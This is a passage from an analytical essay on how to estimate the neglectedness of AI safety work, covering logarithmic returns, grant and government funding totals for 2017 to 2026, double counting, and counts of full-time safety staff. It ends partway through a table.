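The revision could be large for AI safety. Wiblin's solvability score of 4 means that doubling the $10 million he counted would solve about 1% of the problem. Suppose he ignored university research when choosing that score, and Leech then convinced him that academics contribute another $10 million's worth. On the logarithmic model, solvability should fall to 3.5. If the related research were worth a hundred times the direct effort, solvability should fall to 0.3, almost the bottom of the scale.

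This revision is needed if the count stays at $10 million, but if the academics are added to the total, solvability should stay at 4, because that is still the effect of doubling all the resources. Making both changes would penalise AI safety twice for the same research, and making neither would ignore that research.

An uncorrected undercount doesn't change a ranking if it is proportionally the same for every problem. If effective effort were six times direct effort everywhere, every problem would gain the same 1.6 points. But the ratio is likely to be highest for the problems that look most neglected, because their direct totals are so small that even a modest amount of related work is a large multiple of them.

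Averaging different people's estimates of each factor can bring the error back. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, points out that people effectively treat the factors as uncorrelated, and that the resulting bias has no general upper limit. Disagreement about what to count creates a correlation, because people with the smaller total should also have the lower solvability. Suppose half of a panel uses the direct count from the table, half uses the weighted count, and everyone matches their solvability estimate to their count. Averaging their final answers gives 1.35k per billion dollars. Averaging each factor across the panel before multiplying gives 2.47k, which is about half a point too high.

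### When indirect work makes direct work more productive

The model so far treats indirect effort as a substitute for direct effort. When a biomedical researcher answers a question about ageing, the ageing institutes have one fewer to answer. Better laboratory methods instead let each ageing researcher get more done.

*When causes multiply*, a post on the EA Forum, uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, for inputs that strengthen each other. The post applies it to whole causes, such as economic and cultural progress, but it also works for direct and indirect effort:

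> progress = A × Dᵃ × Iᵇ

The exponent a is the percentage by which progress rises when direct effort rises by 1%, and b is the same for indirect effort. The factor A covers everything else that affects progress. If both exponents are 0.5, doubling indirect effort from $10 billion to $20 billion makes an extra dollar of direct effort worth 41% more. In the logarithmic model, the same doubling makes it worth 45% less.

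The scorer needs to know what kind of indirect effort a problem gets, as well as how much. In AI safety, a university paper that explains why altered images fool a model answers one of the open questions, while free software for inspecting neural networks helps everyone working on the questions that remain. Doubling direct effort is still a sound test in principle, because a careful scorer could raise solvability where the related work is mostly tools. But the rule that problems with mostly indirect effort get solved more slowly would lead the same scorer to lower solvability.

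A comment under the post argues that multiplication matters little between large global causes, because effective altruists can't change the proportions by much and diminishing returns within each cause matter more. This is a good argument for someone deciding how to split donations between causes, but it is weaker here because the $10 billion of indirect effort already exists, and the scorer needs to know how it affects the next direct dollar.

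### When returns are not logarithmic

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for the logarithmic curve. He imagines a field with about equal numbers of problems that take ten, a hundred and a thousand days to solve. If harder problems are no more valuable on average and people solve the easiest ones first, each batch takes ten times as much work as the last and does the same amount of good. He finds a similar pattern when people choose the problems with the most benefit for the effort, and when they spread their effort equally over all the problems.

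The case assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, and Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work on all of them at once. By 2,000 units of effort, they have solved 81 problems. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, while a logarithmic curve would cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the field is further from finished and the factor is 1.9.

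A moderately different curve weakens the consistency argument only slightly. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of effective effort, the gap between the two consistent methods in the worked example would be 0.47 points instead of 0.25. A threshold weakens the argument much more. Suppose nothing improves until effective effort reaches $1 billion a year, at which point the problem is solved completely. The two consistent methods then give opposite answers, because doubling direct effort brings the total to $700 million and solves nothing, while doubling everything brings it to $1.2 billion and solves the whole problem.

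This is less serious in practice because scorers rarely know where a threshold is. Cotton-Barratt argues that for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the *expected* benefit should often grow roughly logarithmically. The two methods would then give similar results again, at least until someone learned how hard the problem was.

Increasing returns would be a more basic difficulty. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than among firms in a market, and that returns may even increase. If they do, the next dollar does more good on a problem that already has more resources, which is the opposite of what the neglectedness score implies. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) replace neglectedness with "leverage", which the EA Forum's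 entry describes as how existing work on a problem affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. Leverage allows for constant or increasing returns, but estimating it requires some knowledge of the returns curve, which a resource count alone doesn't provide.

### Whether the resource total is needed at all

If scorers have to think about marginal returns anyway, they could skip the resource total. Michael Wiebe proposes this in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* (2019). He merges solvability and neglectedness into one ratio, so the percentage increase in resources cancels out:

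> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ extra dollar)

In this version, the resource total only shows how far along the returns curve a problem is. Wiebe objects to the claim that mass immunisation is less likely to be a top opportunity because governments and foundations already fund it heavily. That conclusion follows only if other things are equal, since a crowded problem with a better returns curve can still be the best place for the next dollar.

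In the worked example, extra spending at the current level of effort produces progress at a rate of 1.67k per billion dollars. Anyone who knew that rate wouldn't need D, I or w, and so couldn't mismatch them.

But marginal returns are much harder to observe than budgets and payrolls. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing cost-effectiveness directly is sensible where the data exist, as they often do in health. It says this is extremely hard for political advocacy, original research, and fields where nobody has studied the interventions well. Most AI safety work falls into at least one of these categories.

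This reply supports counting all effort better than it supports counting direct effort alone. On the logarithmic curve, doubling all resources solves 0.693k of the problem however crowded the field is, so only the resource total reflects crowding. With a direct count, the solvability estimate has to account for much of the crowding, and nobody can look up solvability. The weak point of the weighted count is w. If w were 0.01 instead of 0.05, effective effort would be $200 million and the neglectedness score would be almost a point higher. Still, how much a dollar of biomedicine does for ageing is a narrower question than how solvable ageing is, and critics can argue about it separately.

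Scorers can prevent the mismatch, whichever count they use, by including a sum of money in the solvability estimate. For example, they can write "another $100 million a year of direct work would solve 1%" instead of "a doubling would solve 1%", which is ambiguous. Dividing the 1% by the $100 million also gives an estimate of Wiebe's ratio.

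## Adding up philanthropic grants and government budgets

Grants are the easiest part of the resource total to count, because many funders publish what they gave, to whom and when. Turning those lists into a yearly total requires choosing the funders, selecting the grants that meet the counting rule, assigning each one to a year, removing money that one funder passed to another, and estimating the giving of funders that publish nothing. Nearly all the disagreement between totals comes from these choices.

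### Totals before 2025

Farquhar forecast about $9 million for 2017. In 2020, 80,000 Hours used the grants database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to estimate that effective altruists had spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The neglectedness scores are 8.1 for the 2017 figure, 6.8 for the 2019 figure, and 8.0 to 6.6 for Ord's range.

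McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) starts from these estimates and then goes through the major funds' grant lists. It covers research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, including existential risk, but not work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. For 2023, McAleese found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes investor Jaan Tallinn's money, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects. The total is about $80 million, a score of 6.2.

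McAleese's chart of yearly spending leaves out most small funds, individual donors, university grants and the safety teams of AI companies, but the post estimates these separately. The companies' teams are the largest item at $32 million a year, and universities contributed $11 million in 2023. AI companies had also announced two new grant programmes worth $10 million each, and individuals gave about $2 million. These additions bring the 2023 total to about $145 million and the score to 5.7. The total somewhat overstates spending in 2023, because one of the company programmes paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025.

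### The 2026 figures

The fullest current list of funders with yearly totals is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026 edition) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public project proposals. Manifund describes the figures as rough, often best guesses from public information, and does not sum them across funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
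| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from its announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
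| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Ten months, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10M | Pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1M | $4M | Estimate |
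| **Sum** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

The 2025 sum is more than 60 times the 2017 forecast and lowers the score from 8.1 to 4.5. The 2026 sum gives a score of 3.5. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so a mistake in its figure matters more than mistakes in the figures for all the small funders.

The two columns also record different things, since most of the 2025 figures come from grants that funders have already made, while most of the 2026 figures are plans. Whether expected giving belongs in today's total is a separate question about the choice of period, but some of the 2026 figures are weak even as forecasts. Longview, which advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them, has taken down the page with its $200 million target. In a later job advertisement, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger"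 than 2025.

### Counting the same money twice

Funders often give to other funders. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. Any of that money that BlueDot passes on appears in both Coefficient's row for 2025 and BlueDot's row for 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so those grants are in both rows. When the LTFF closed in August 2026, it sent most of its remaining $3.7 million to the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons, which runs joint grant rounds for several donors.

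Manifund acknowledges the overlap but thinks it doesn't change the picture. Even if every dollar in the rows for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund came from another row, the overlap would be $68 million, or about 4% of the 2026 sum. Removing it would raise the score by 0.03 points.

Double counting becomes more serious when someone combines lists of different kinds. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, so anyone who added FAR.AI's income to those funders' grants would count much of it twice. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund's $10 million or more came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI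 as well as from Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and other philanthropists. That money could appear in separate lists of company spending, philanthropic grants and funds.

Government programmes can also include private money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese mentions this contribution, but the separate estimate for universities includes the full $10 million a year. A reader who added that estimate to Open Philanthropy's grants would count a quarter of the programme twice.

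The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each dollar at the funder that gives it to the people doing the work, and to exclude transfers between funders on the list. McAleese did this for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to it from Open Philanthropy's total.

Overlaps between advisers are harder to remove, because advisers report money they influenced rather than money they owned. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving reported directing more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If one of those donors also took advice from Longview, both organisations could reasonably claim the same gift. Detecting the overlap would require a list that names the original donor, and many large donors prefer to stay anonymous.

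### Pledges, awards and spending

A funder may announce a budget, approve a grant, and pay it, and the recipient may then take years to spend the money. Adding figures from different stages mixes planned work with work already done.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the clearest case. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. It had not published a list of the grants by 1 November, and the $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate. The programme also covers biological threats, cyber-attacks and AI's effects on young people, so part of the money would fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety even if the foundation paid all of it.

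Some announced money never arrives, and a large endowment is a poor guide to how much a funder gives. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but the statement is no longer on its website and the fund seems not to have made the grants. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which McAleese left out of the chart. One reader of the post expected the institute's annual giving to be about 10% of a fund of more than $500 million, but the institute listed eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.08 million.

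Many of Coefficient Giving's grants cover several years. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people in the field), and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Spread evenly, these two grants come to about $35 million and $23 million a year.

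The same adjustment to the whole portfolio makes a large difference. Suppose recipients spend every award evenly over two years, starting in the year they receive it. Spending in 2026 would be half of the 2025 commitments plus half of the 2026 ones, or about $676 million. If every award lasted three years, spending would be a third of each of the last three years' commitments:

> ($168M + $351M + $1,000M) ÷ 3 = $506M

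That is half the headline figure, and the gap is this large only because giving is growing so fast. If Coefficient Giving committed the same amount every year, annual commitments and spending would match, however long the grants lasted. When giving grows quickly, the total of new awards in a year exceeds what is spent on funded work that year.

### Turning part of a year into a whole year

People compiling funding totals often have figures for only part of the current year and scale them up. For BlueDot, Manifund took about $9.1 million of grants made in ten months and extrapolated to a full-year total of $11 million. This works reasonably well for organisations that make hundreds of small grants at a steady rate.

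Doubling half a year's grants to estimate the annual total works badly for funders that make a few large grants. In an earlier edition of the table, the compilers estimated that Longview would give $350 million in 2026. The total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and they doubled the $177 million increase. The November edition lowers the estimate to $200 million, which may be too low. If the whole increase was new giving to AI safety, the new estimate leaves only $23 million for the second half of the year.

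Large funders' grantmaking can be uneven. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Multiplying the August figure by twelve gives an annual total of $4.2 billion, while scaling up the $287 million of 2026 grants in its public lists by mid-October gives about $360 million. The organisation's own forecast is between these, at more than $1 billion. For a funder like this, using the previous full year's total or asking for a forecast is better than extrapolating.

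### Grants that never reach a database

The public lists fall far short of Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2026 because they omit several of its biggest grants: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), the $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those three grants total $240 million, almost exactly what the database had listed for Coefficient's main AI fund for 2026 by mid-October.

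Missing a grant matters more than it used to because grants have become so large. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million when McAleese examined its grants. The Resolution grant equals 28% of the 2025 total.

Other funders deliberately keep their records private. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors so that it can support confidential or riskier projects, according to its fundraising post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety capacity in Europe and Asia, deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but the table has no 2025 figure for it, so adding up the table counts its 2025 funding as zero.

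Published grant lists also change. In two weeks, the recorded 2025 giving of one Coefficient fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because the dates or categories of some grants had changed. A careful total therefore includes the date the records were downloaded. Lists can also be incomplete. The LTFF's public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million.

Manifund has tried to fill the gaps with Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, published at the project's launch in August 2026, reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders. By November the figure was $3.5 billion. This total covers many years, and treating it as annual spending in the scoring formula would give a score of 2.9 instead of the 4.5 for 2025. Manifund also warns that most of the cause labels were assigned by AI and may be wrong, and that the totals for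 funders that report nothing are guesses. For example, Trace lists the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving as $25 million, while the Bulletin gives $40 million, based on private communications.

### Funders with more than one cause

SFF gave $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI. One reader of its grant list checked the websites of all 89 recipients and assigned each organisation to one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years.

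The *minimum* for a cause includes only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The *maximum* also includes the full grant to any organisation that has it as one of two causes. The best guess is the midpoint of the two.

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $30.6M | $29.4M |
| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.9M | $2.6M |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.3M | $0.2M |
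| Everything else | $1.3M | $2.9M | $2.1M |

Treating all $34.2 million as AI funding would overstate the AI part by about 16%. Most of the overstatement comes from grants that clearly went to other causes, which a reader could remove by going through the list. A small part comes from the doubtful cases, which are organisations with two causes. These received only $2.5 million, and AI was one of the two causes in every case.

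The halfway point is a convention and isn't based on evidence about how recipients spent the money. Its advantage is that the best guesses add up to the total SFF gave, whereas the maximums add up to $36.7 million, which is more than SFF gave. Another weakness is that the classification identifies organisations that work on AI, but not all work on AI is safety work. Someone applying a strict counting rule would have to go through the $29.4 million again.

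The same correction could be larger for other funders. Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" for 2026 covers all its focus areas, which include animal welfare and democracy as well as AI. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes all $85 million of a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million may be a better guide, though it could leave out some policy grants that belong in the total. Manifund did separate causes for Longview, counting $60 million for AI safety out of the more than $75 million Longview directed.

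Suppose we use Coefficient's own figure, keep only the AI part of SFF, remove the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants from Manifund's row, and add the Future of Life Institute. The 2025 sum then falls from $566 million to about $508 million, and the score rises from 4.5 to 4.6. For 2026 we can be much stricter by spreading Coefficient's awards over three years and dropping the OpenAI Foundation. This leaves $1.1 billion, which scores 3.9 instead of 3.5. The errors amount to hundreds of millions of dollars, but the field has grown so much that they no longer change the score much.

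### Money for election campaigns

Grant lists mostly omit what supporters of AI safety give to political candidates. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the current US election cycle by mid-October. This total includes gifts from AI researchers and spending by Guardrails Alliance, a group that tech workers support. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million, but adding that to the $48 million would count most of it twice.

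None of this money counts under a content rule that covers only technical questions, but some of it counts under a motive rule, since it supports candidates who favour regulating AI. Several donors told Axios that they gave mainly because they feared industry spending would silence politicians, not to promote a particular policy. Candidates may also favour regulation because of jobs, children or the electricity use of data centres. The $48 million is therefore an upper limit on election spending aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

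If a count includes grants to groups that lobby for AI laws, it would be odd to leave out money that helps elect the people who vote on those laws. This money is best listed on a separate line that readers can include or remove. Federal election cycles last two years, so the annual figure is about $24 million. Counting it lowers the 2025 score by less than 0.05 points.

Leading the Future, an opposing political group backed by technology executives and investors, had more than $31 million left at the end of June. This money belongs in the estimate of solvability, because an opponent's advertising makes a race harder to win. Subtracting it from the safety total would repeat the mistake of subtracting capabilities work.

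### Government budgets

Public budgets are official, but a headline figure may be a request, a legal ceiling or money for several years. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, has had several different figures in 2026:

- $10 million is the most that Congress appropriated (actually made available) for the 2026 fiscal year.
- $20 million a year is what a House bill would *authorise* from 2027 to 2032, which permits later spending but doesn't provide any money.
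- $28 million is the administration's request for 2027, up from $11 million.
- $100 million a year was in an amendment that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, withdrew.

The request comes from Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, and the other three figures come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Only the first belongs in a count of current resources. Congress has not settled 2027 funding, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Mistakenly counting the withdrawn $100 million would make CAISI's budget look ten times as large as it is.

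CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts the institute's spending on AI research and measurement at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI. The other $45 million might count under the widest definition of AI safety, but much of it would not count under a definition limited to catastrophic risks.

Britain spends several times as much as the United States on its equivalent body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allotted the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). Reports of the settlement often give the four-year total of £240 million, which is four times the annual figure. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but gave no period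 for spending it. The institute's annual budget will rise to £100 million if it spends this money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180 million for a single year if it spends it all in that year.

The institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million to fund alignment research. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others contributed, but the amount each gave is not public. Adding the £27 million to the institute's budget and to the funders' grants could count the same money twice, so it is safer to leave it out of the government total until someone publishes the breakdown.

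Budgets for promoting AI should not be counted as safety spending, even though governments often announce the two together. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million is part of £2 billion for a national AI plan that also pays for more computing power and a unit to build up British AI. Over four years, £2 billion is £500 million a year, or about $670 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Counting the whole plan as safety spending would add more than all the philanthropic grants of 2025 combined.

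The October package needs the same sorting. It includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for cyber-defence and £60 million to invest in British AI companies. The investment fund counts as promotion. The biological and cyber programmes mostly use AI to defend against other dangers, so they fit better under biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Even a safety institute's budget can mix purposes. Gates and Szakal describe CAISI's proposed expansion as a way both to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI and to test systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. In Britain, DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and does research on safety and security. The department's budget table gives the institute a single line, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to testing and how much to research.

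The split between research, evaluation and enforcement matters to donors. Research can solve a problem for every developer, evaluation shows whether a particular model is dangerous, and enforcement makes companies act on the result. A donor who funds research is therefore not competing with evaluation or enforcement budgets for the same opportunities. All three count towards the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a useful table would have a column for each. The British and American institutes do research and evaluation but can't fine companies. The European Union's AI Office enforces the law but also promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget belongs in the table.

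The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of ambitious science, has an AI safety programme, but its total budget of £184 million for 2025/26 also covers many other fields. Counting ARIA's whole budget would nearly quadruple the British figure.

At the same exchange rate, the UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million. Adding CAISI's $10 million gives $99 million, although the British and American financial years start six months apart. Including the corrected philanthropic figure for 2025 brings the total to about $607 million and the score to 4.4. The total is a minimum because it leaves out ARIA's safety programme, the EU AI Office, Canada's safety institute and everything China spends. If those together came to another $99 million, the score would fall only to 4.3.

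## Counting the people who work on AI safety

A neglectedness score can also use the number of full-time staff working on a problem. Published headcounts for AI safety range from about 300 in 2022 to "a few thousand" in 2026, and most are in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two researchers who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE.

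### Three methods

The usual method is to list the organisations in the field and estimate how many people at each one work on safety. Anyone can check each entry, but the total leaves out people whose employer isn't listed.

Listing individuals from their publications finds some of those people. Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the 2023 funding figures, did this for part of a headcount in 2022. He looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and added about 80 people to his count of staff at the organisations he had listed. This method can count people twice. When a reader checked eight of the site's leading authors that year, four or five already worked at listed organisations.

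One can also start with a larger population and estimate what share of it works on safety. In 2021, for example, about 450 of some 2,000 people highly engaged in effective altruism worked on AI safety. The same approach can count university researchers who never call their work AI safety, but computer science is so large that a small error in the estimated share changes the count by hundreds of people.

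### Hilton's estimate of direct work

Hilton (2023) drew on all of these methods in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*. He made three estimates of the FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI, each with a 90% confidence interval.

| Starting point | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
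| Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic computer science | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the rows with a geometric mean (multiply the three numbers and take the cube root), which gives the largest estimate less influence than an ordinary average would. The result was about 312 technical and 107 governance FTEs, which he reported as roughly 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The neglectedness score falls from 7.4 at 200 people to 6.0 at 1,000.

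His strict rules for inclusion left out people still training for the field, engineers whose systems safety researchers might use but which had another main purpose, and work on other harms from AI that helps with existential risk only indirectly. David Krueger, who leads an academic safety group that the lists include, objected that this approach discounts many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it counts. This is the usual objection to rules based on motive.

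Hilton spent about two days on the estimate. An earlier version had taken three or four hours and given 300. He didn't think the change from 300 to 400 mattered for anyone's decisions, and the scoring formula supports this view, since the change lowers the score by only a quarter of a point.

Including support staff makes a much larger difference. Hilton estimated that about 800 more people work in "complementary roles", based on the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data. Adding them raises the total to 1,200 and lowers the score from 6.8 to 5.8. His 90% interval for these roles ran from 2 to 2,357, so this part of the count is close to a guess.

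### McAleese's count of organisations

McAleese published a new count in September 2025. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites himself. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs.

His technical list had 70 organisations with 645 FTEs. Some had closed, which left 620 FTEs active in 2025. The non-technical list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, had 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. He rounded 620 to 600 and 489 to 500, for a total of 1,100 and a score of 5.9. His 2022 total was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers.

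| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | none listed | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | none listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | none listed | 40 |
| METR (an evaluator of AI models) | 31 | none listed |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | none listed | 25 |

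The list contained at least one mistake. Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, appeared twice on the technical list, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether the larger number included volunteers, McAleese said it was an error and that he would remove the duplicate. A revised count has 604 active technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones at 49 organisations, so the rounded total is still 1,100.

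### How much the field grew

Part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year, comes from a longer list. McAleese's fitted curves for the 2025 data show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Those rates imply that the 2025 list would have had about 340 technical and 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, or 570 in all, so the field would have roughly doubled since then. Most of the gap between 570 and his earlier estimate of 400 is in non-technical staff, which he had put at only 100.

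The fitted curves probably understate growth because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. For example, he counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers in every year since the company was founded in 2010. His 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing.

One reader noticed that the estimates for past years were much higher in the second version than in the first. The technical figure for 2016, for example, rose from under 50 to over 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count is probably also too low, and the true number is perhaps 50% to 100% higher. That would mean 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs and a score between 5.6 and 5.3. But this correction is likely too big, because the change of model explains some of the upward revision.

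### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

The most important criticism, from an academic who works on technical safety, was that McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many researchers work mostly or entirely on safety at places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations. The critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and the "responsible AI" centres of American universities. McAleese agreed, and said that his count left out, for example, someone who divides their time between ordinary research on language models and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people.

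Counts can also be too high when they include broad institutes. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that its 25 FTEs covered a wide range of work on ethics, governance and the humanities, and that maybe a quarter of it was relevant to the risks of transformative AI. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organisation and may have guessed too high. In 2022, readers had persuaded him to cut his figure for the same centre from 10 to 4.

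The overcount is fairly small, though. Four broad institutes on the list, the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have 75 FTEs between them. If only a quarter of their work is relevant, that number falls to 19, which shrinks the estimated field by 5% and raises the score by less than 0.05 points.

The same researcher complained that the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but none of its main competitors. McAleese promised to add more companies. The list then included OpenAI, with 10 FTEs, but not Anthropic, although Anthropic refers to its Policy and Safeguards teams on its research page.

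### Checking the company entries

The technical entries for the companies also look low. McAleese filed Anthropic's 40 FTEs under interpretability, but the company lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and the "frontier red team", which studies dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Forty people across those four teams would average ten per team. When asked about the small numbers, McAleese said he had used the companies' research agendas and publications, had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and could be underestimating.

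In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's safety staff said that any number from 30 to 50 was a defensible count of the people on its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). That range excluded people working on the safety of current products. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and had already grown by another 37% in 2024, so 30 was probably too low by September 2025.

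Deciding whom to count at Google has since become harder. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team once did much of the company's frontier safety work, which is now spread across "a huge number of teams". The entry *Google Deepmind* in an online review of safety research lists seven safety groups, including a mitigations group that works on banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. A count of work on loss of control alone might leave that group out, while a count covering all AI catastrophes would include at least part of it. Rohin Shah, who heads the alignment team, also told Wiblin that a production model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can upset the others in unexpected ways. Engineers who deal with those side effects also do some safety work, but hardly any headcount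 would include them.

Counts of OpenAI's safety staff can vary widely depending on the definition used. The company's team for aligning superhuman AI had about 20 people in 2023. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. An entry of 15 is believable for the staff still doing that kind of work, but a tally from March 2026 puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200.

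In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that the leading AI companies employ 373 safety staff, about 3.4% of their workforce. The company counts range from 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. These figures are rough, and the column doesn't clearly define a safety role. Alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), content moderation and policy are different jobs, and a count limited to catastrophic risks would include only some of them.

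Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's survey of the whole field in 2026, but Olson's figure can replace its company entries. The survey listed a total of 110 FTEs for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Using Olson's 373 instead brings the field to about 1,360 FTEs and the score to 5.7.

### From 400 to a few thousand

Growth can explain only part of the gap between McAleese's 1,100 and the "few thousand" people in the current 80,000 Hours profile, because another year of growth at 20% to 30% would bring his total to about 1,400. The rest must come from differences in what the two figures measure.

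| Count | What it covers | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
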